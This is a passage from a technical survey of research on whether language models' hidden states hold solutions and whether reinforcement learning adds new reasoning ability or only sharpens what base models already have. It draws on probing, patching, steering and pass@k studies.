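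States from verbs worked more often than states from numbers in a calculation (41.8% versus 13.2% in Llama). Mehrafarin and colleagues take this to mean that the verbs' states contain richer information about the solution. But patches from verbs were also more likely to make the model write out its steps, which could explain some of the difference. Comparing only cases where the model gave a full solution reduces this effect, and verbs still did better, so their states probably also carry some information about the problem.

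Patches succeeded less often when the written solution was wrong. For these problems, the mean success rate was 12.6% and the median was 8.1%. A randomly chosen correctly solved problem had a higher success rate than a randomly chosen wrongly solved one 82% of the time. Differences in difficulty would also produce this pattern, since a new attempt at a harder problem is more likely to fail. A useful baseline would be how often the model solves the same problems when it writes several new solutions without patching.

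All of these states come from a run in which the model had already written some working, so they can't show that the answer was present when the model had to respond immediately.

### Mistakes in the internal plan

Part 2.1 of Allen-Zhu and Li's series (2024) used probes and found that when a model writes a wrong solution, its hidden states are often wrong too. This is evidence against the view that hidden states usually contain a correct solution even when the written one is wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on generated word problems, for example about the number of backpacks in each classroom. Every problem mentions quantities that the answer doesn't need, and the training solutions leave these out, so a model has to work out which quantities are needed.

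At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a nearly linear probe could predict whether the solution would need a given quantity, with at least 99.6% accuracy on problems of the training difficulty. Probes on an untrained network did much worse. In a 20-layer model, the probe needed deeper layers to identify quantities that were more dependency steps away from the one asked about, which suggests that the model traces the dependencies backwards layer by layer.

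Models failed to learn this kind of backward search on star graphs. Here they learned it with ordinary next-token training, perhaps because the training problems varied in length and many were easy.

The models sometimes calculated a quantity they didn't need, mostly when the researchers replaced a problem's question with a new one. In 51% to 83% of these cases, the probe had already classified the quantity as necessary before the first step, even though its overall accuracy on such problems was between 90% and 99%. The probe's mistakes therefore tended to coincide with those in the text. These solutions still reached the right answer despite the extra step.

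For wrong solutions, the evidence comes from probes at the start of each sentence rather than before the first step. The researchers looked at the first wrong step in each solution, where the model tried to calculate a quantity that was unnecessary or could not yet be calculated. In 39% to 60% of cases, the probe wrongly marked that quantity as both necessary and ready to calculate. The researchers conclude that errors mainly come from such mistakes in the model's internal state, but the figures support this for only about half of the errors. In the rest, the probe was right but the model still wrote the wrong step.

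Both kinds of failure therefore seem to occur in the same models. But the team didn't change any hidden states, and a difficult problem could have caused errors in the probe and the model separately.

A model can also start with the wrong plan and still solve the problem when a later patching intervention makes it start again.

### Parts of a solution and the whole

A hidden state may also contain parts of the right answer but not all of it. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The models saw a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour, compatibility with other items and other properties. They usually had to choose three items that together fitted a budget and met several other conditions. Each grid had only one valid choice.

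Google's Gemma 3 27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but it made a valid choice from a grid of eight only 19.75% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly on 362 of the eight-card grids, but it chose a valid set on only 5.8% of those grids.

The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the models answered. Some probes predicted whether a particular item belonged to the valid set. With eight items, their average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 in the four models tested. Probes that predicted whether the model would answer correctly had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.61.

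These probes measure different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Whether an item belongs to the valid set depends only on the cards, and a probe might partly infer it from simple clues such as a high cost or a short list of compatible items. Predicting success is harder to test because the models made few valid choices with eight items, leaving few positive examples.

Even so, partial information about each item is far from a complete solution. If a probe judged each of eight items correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight right only about 6% of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models had represented a complete solution.

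In their patching experiment, they altered one item outside the valid set to make it look attractive, and kept the cases where this turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then copied the hidden states for the whole prompt from the original version into the altered one. With four items, copying after the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B restored a valid answer in 96% of cases. Copying states from a different problem, a control that the experiment with written solutions lacked, never did, so the repair depended on the content of the copied states. But replacing every state so early is almost the same as giving the model the original grid, so the repair doesn't show that the failing run contained the solution.

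Mehrafarin and colleagues could run a similar comparison by copying states from a different problem's written solution. If those patches worked nearly as well, the original patches would mostly be prompting the model to write out its steps. If they failed, the original states would have to carry problem-specific information.

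## Reasoning that base models rarely show unprompted

When the best language models solve multi-step problems, they write out long reasoning in which they check intermediate results, identify mistakes and try other approaches. Base models rarely do this unprompted, so developers train them further to do it. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability base models already have from next-token training.

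Two kinds of further training are relevant here. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of solutions with correct answers and lowers the probability of the rest. In distillation, the model learns to predict solutions that a stronger model wrote. Distillation uses the same next-token loss as base training, so the two differ mainly in the training text.

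### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours its base model already has. They tested this by steering base models to behave like "thinking models", their name for models with either kind of further training.

To find the behaviours, they first had each thinking model write solutions and averaged its hidden states over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each average from a few directions chosen from a limited set. The final sets had only 5 to 15 directions, so each direction came to represent a kind of sentence, such as one that checks a result or sets a subgoal. When they retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, 93% of the directions matched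 between runs.

Next, they trained a steering vector for each behaviour. They ran the base model on the thinking model's solutions and found the tokens where the two models' top choices differed. They used the autoencoder to assign each position to a behaviour, based on the thinking model's hidden state. They then adjusted the vectors and a small network that sets their strength so that the base model would predict the thinking model's token.

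The resulting hybrid runs both models on the same text. If their top tokens agree, it outputs that token. Otherwise, the thinking model's hidden state selects a behaviour, and the base model generates the next token with that behaviour's vector added.

The team measured how much of the accuracy gap the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking model − base)

Three thinking models built on Qwen2.5-32B give the clearest comparison, because they start from the same base model and reach similar accuracy. These are the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

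| Thinking model | Further training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of maths problems, recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and about 8% for the four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for the distilled models, which matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. Steering recovered essentially nothing for the two smallest distilled models.

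They conclude that distillation teaches new behaviours, whereas reinforcement learning coordinates existing ones. This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards the model's own solutions, while distillation trains the model to imitate another. But they accept that their vectors may have missed what distillation changed. All four models trained by reinforcement learning also came from the Qwen2.5 family, so the 76% may not hold for other base models.

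### How much help the thinking model gives

The hybrid relies on the thinking model as well as the base model. The thinking model determines when to steer and which vector to use, and the team trained the vectors on its text. For each pair of models, the team trained three sets of vectors and kept the set that did best on separate problems with known answers.

Control experiments on two of the pairs show that these choices matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but choosing behaviours at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the 32-billion-parameter model and made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse.

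Each vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the solution to any particular one. Much of what is needed to solve a problem must therefore come from the base model's weights. Steering could in principle carry enough information to specify an answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it can't because only 5% to 12% of tokens are steered. In a 500-token solution with 12% of tokens steered, 60 choices among 15 behaviours could carry up to 234 bits, and the choice of positions another 265. A three-digit answer needs about 10 bits. The vectors are probably too crude to spell out an answer, but the choice of positions still marks where the base model is about to write something different from the thinking model. Having the base model write its second-choice token at those points, instead of steering it, would show how much marking them helps on its own.

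Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured the value of such help more directly. They used 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but changed some of its tokens:

| Change to the base model's writing | Right answers |
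|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Begin with "Alright", and use its own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Starting the base model's response with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third of the gain from training. The base model wrote the rest without help, so this part of the gain came from ability it already had. Using the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain. The base model could evidently continue from those choices, but it didn't make them itself.

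The choices also weren't mainly about when to reflect. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, Zhang and colleagues found that about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or words that signal a pause or a second look. Inserting "Wait" by rule did harm, perhaps because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. These results fit poorly with the idea that the base model supplies the reasoning and the thinking model supplies only the timing.

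Some of the benefit of further training has little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*) steered an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters towards features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. This recovered about 80% of the gain from that training, mostly because the model put its answers in the required format 60% of the time instead of 9%. When the grader ignored format, accuracy changed much less, though it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more training steps. Venhoff and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, so format probably explains less of their result.

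### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

A base model can also contain a direction that affects reasoning without using it for that purpose. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. It compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

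The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the base model on the same text. They averaged its layer-10 hidden states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted its average state over the whole text. Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector from the distilled model's own hidden states worked about equally well, and the two vectors were similar (cosine similarity 0.74).

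Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. The simplest explanation is that next-token training had produced a direction that represents something about the text, and distillation taught later layers to respond to it by backtracking. The vector didn't directly raise the logits of words such as "wait", so it wasn't just a direction for outputting those words. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though the increase was smaller.

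The direction was active throughout the text and didn't reliably indicate where backtracking would occur, so it probably doesn't mean "backtrack now", even in the distilled model. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals. Their main measure counted only "wait" and "hmm", so it would miss changes of approach that the base model made without either word. Still, Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair of models and recovered between −5.5% and 1.2% of the gap. For this pair, both studies suggest that distillation added something that steering the base model didn't reproduce.

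### One attempt or 256

Researchers can also compare models before and after reinforcement learning by sampling many solutions. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. As with the repeated patches in the previous section, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training can therefore raise one measure and lower the other. Here is an invented example with two problems:

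| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more maths, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. A distilled model, by contrast, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

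Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more common without adding new reasoning abilities. As further evidence, they show that, on two problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same average probability per token as its own more typical ones. But an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 changes this measure by less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a small share of tokens can account for most of the difference.

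### Lucky guesses and hidden gains

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 from AIME. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

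In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a solution as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024. The judge was a reasoning model, so it may have favoured solutions written in a familiar style, although the team checked its reliability by hand. They also proved that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because sound reasoning could already have been present but rare in the base model.

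A stronger reply is that average pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Chance accounts for some of these changes. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so it may succeed in the next 256 attempts without having learned anything.

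Their intervention is better evidence. Training usually takes about eight samples per problem. If one of them is right, the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so training on it can't raise pass@256 much. Training only on problems where all eight samples had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but the only large gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three problems out of 30.

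Common training methods score each solution relative to the average for its group, so if every solution to a problem fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a few solutions from a teacher for 20 hard problems in each of three rounds. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain may be distillation from the teacher's solutions.

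### Newer results

The clearest counterexample comes from writing formal specifications of the conditions a program's output must satisfy. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares a 27-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts, the earlier version solved 85.7% of the test problems and the later one 96.3%. The later version solved 33 problems that the earlier one missed, and missed 1 that the earlier one solved. The earlier version had already been fine-tuned for the task, so this isn't a comparison with a base model. The gap was also narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. Still, the later version did better with 8 attempts than the earlier one with 256.

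Results in maths are more mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model scored 61.6% with 256 attempts and the trained model scored 61.4%. When the base model used some of the trained model's tokens, it scored 67.5%, which is significantly better than the trained model but not clearly better than the base model alone. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that weren't reflected in its own pass@256, perhaps because its solutions had become less varied.

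Studies of hidden states also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions and trained probes to detect them from the hidden states of a small instruction-tuned model. The probes' AUROC stayed between about 0.80 and 0.84 throughout reinforcement learning, while pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They conclude that training changed the model's output rather than its internal representation of mistakes. But the gain in accuracy was small, and a probe for planted mistakes could easily miss improvements in planning or in how the model uses information about mistakes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were near zero early in training and later became clearly positive. The claim that training built these behaviours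 from scratch is also hard to establish, because a feature can exist before it has any measurable role in reasoning.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

The two sides disagree partly because an improvement in old skills can look like a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. The model will solve the problem in about 0.004% of attempts, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is only about 1%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem in about 12% of attempts. This would count as a new ability under pass@256, although the model could already do every step.

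The model must also be able to combine the steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested problems that chain together several calculations. Reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five calculations if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could do each calculation separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also reports that training in stages enabled a model to completely solve an unfamiliar family of artificial problems.

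Yue and colleagues therefore seem right about much of the reinforcement learning they tested, but not about a general limit. Du and colleagues support them with 29 school maths problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and was right in 23.5% of single attempts.

Even then, the base model had the ability only in a limited sense, because one correct solution among many samples is of little use unless something can identify it. The same was true of the facts that models could rank correctly but seldom produced. During reinforcement learning, a program that checks the answers identifies the correct solutions, and training gradually removes the need for this check.

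Language models that began with next-token training and were then trained further now help to prove major open theorems, so next-token training is a good enough starting point for very advanced reasoning. But these proofs also depend on everything developers added later, so they don't by themselves show what the base model contained. A base model would probably never produce a whole proof in any practical number of samples, but this could be because it lacks an essential idea or because it is slightly unreliable at each of thousands of steps. Testing it on each step separately would help to distinguish these explanations.
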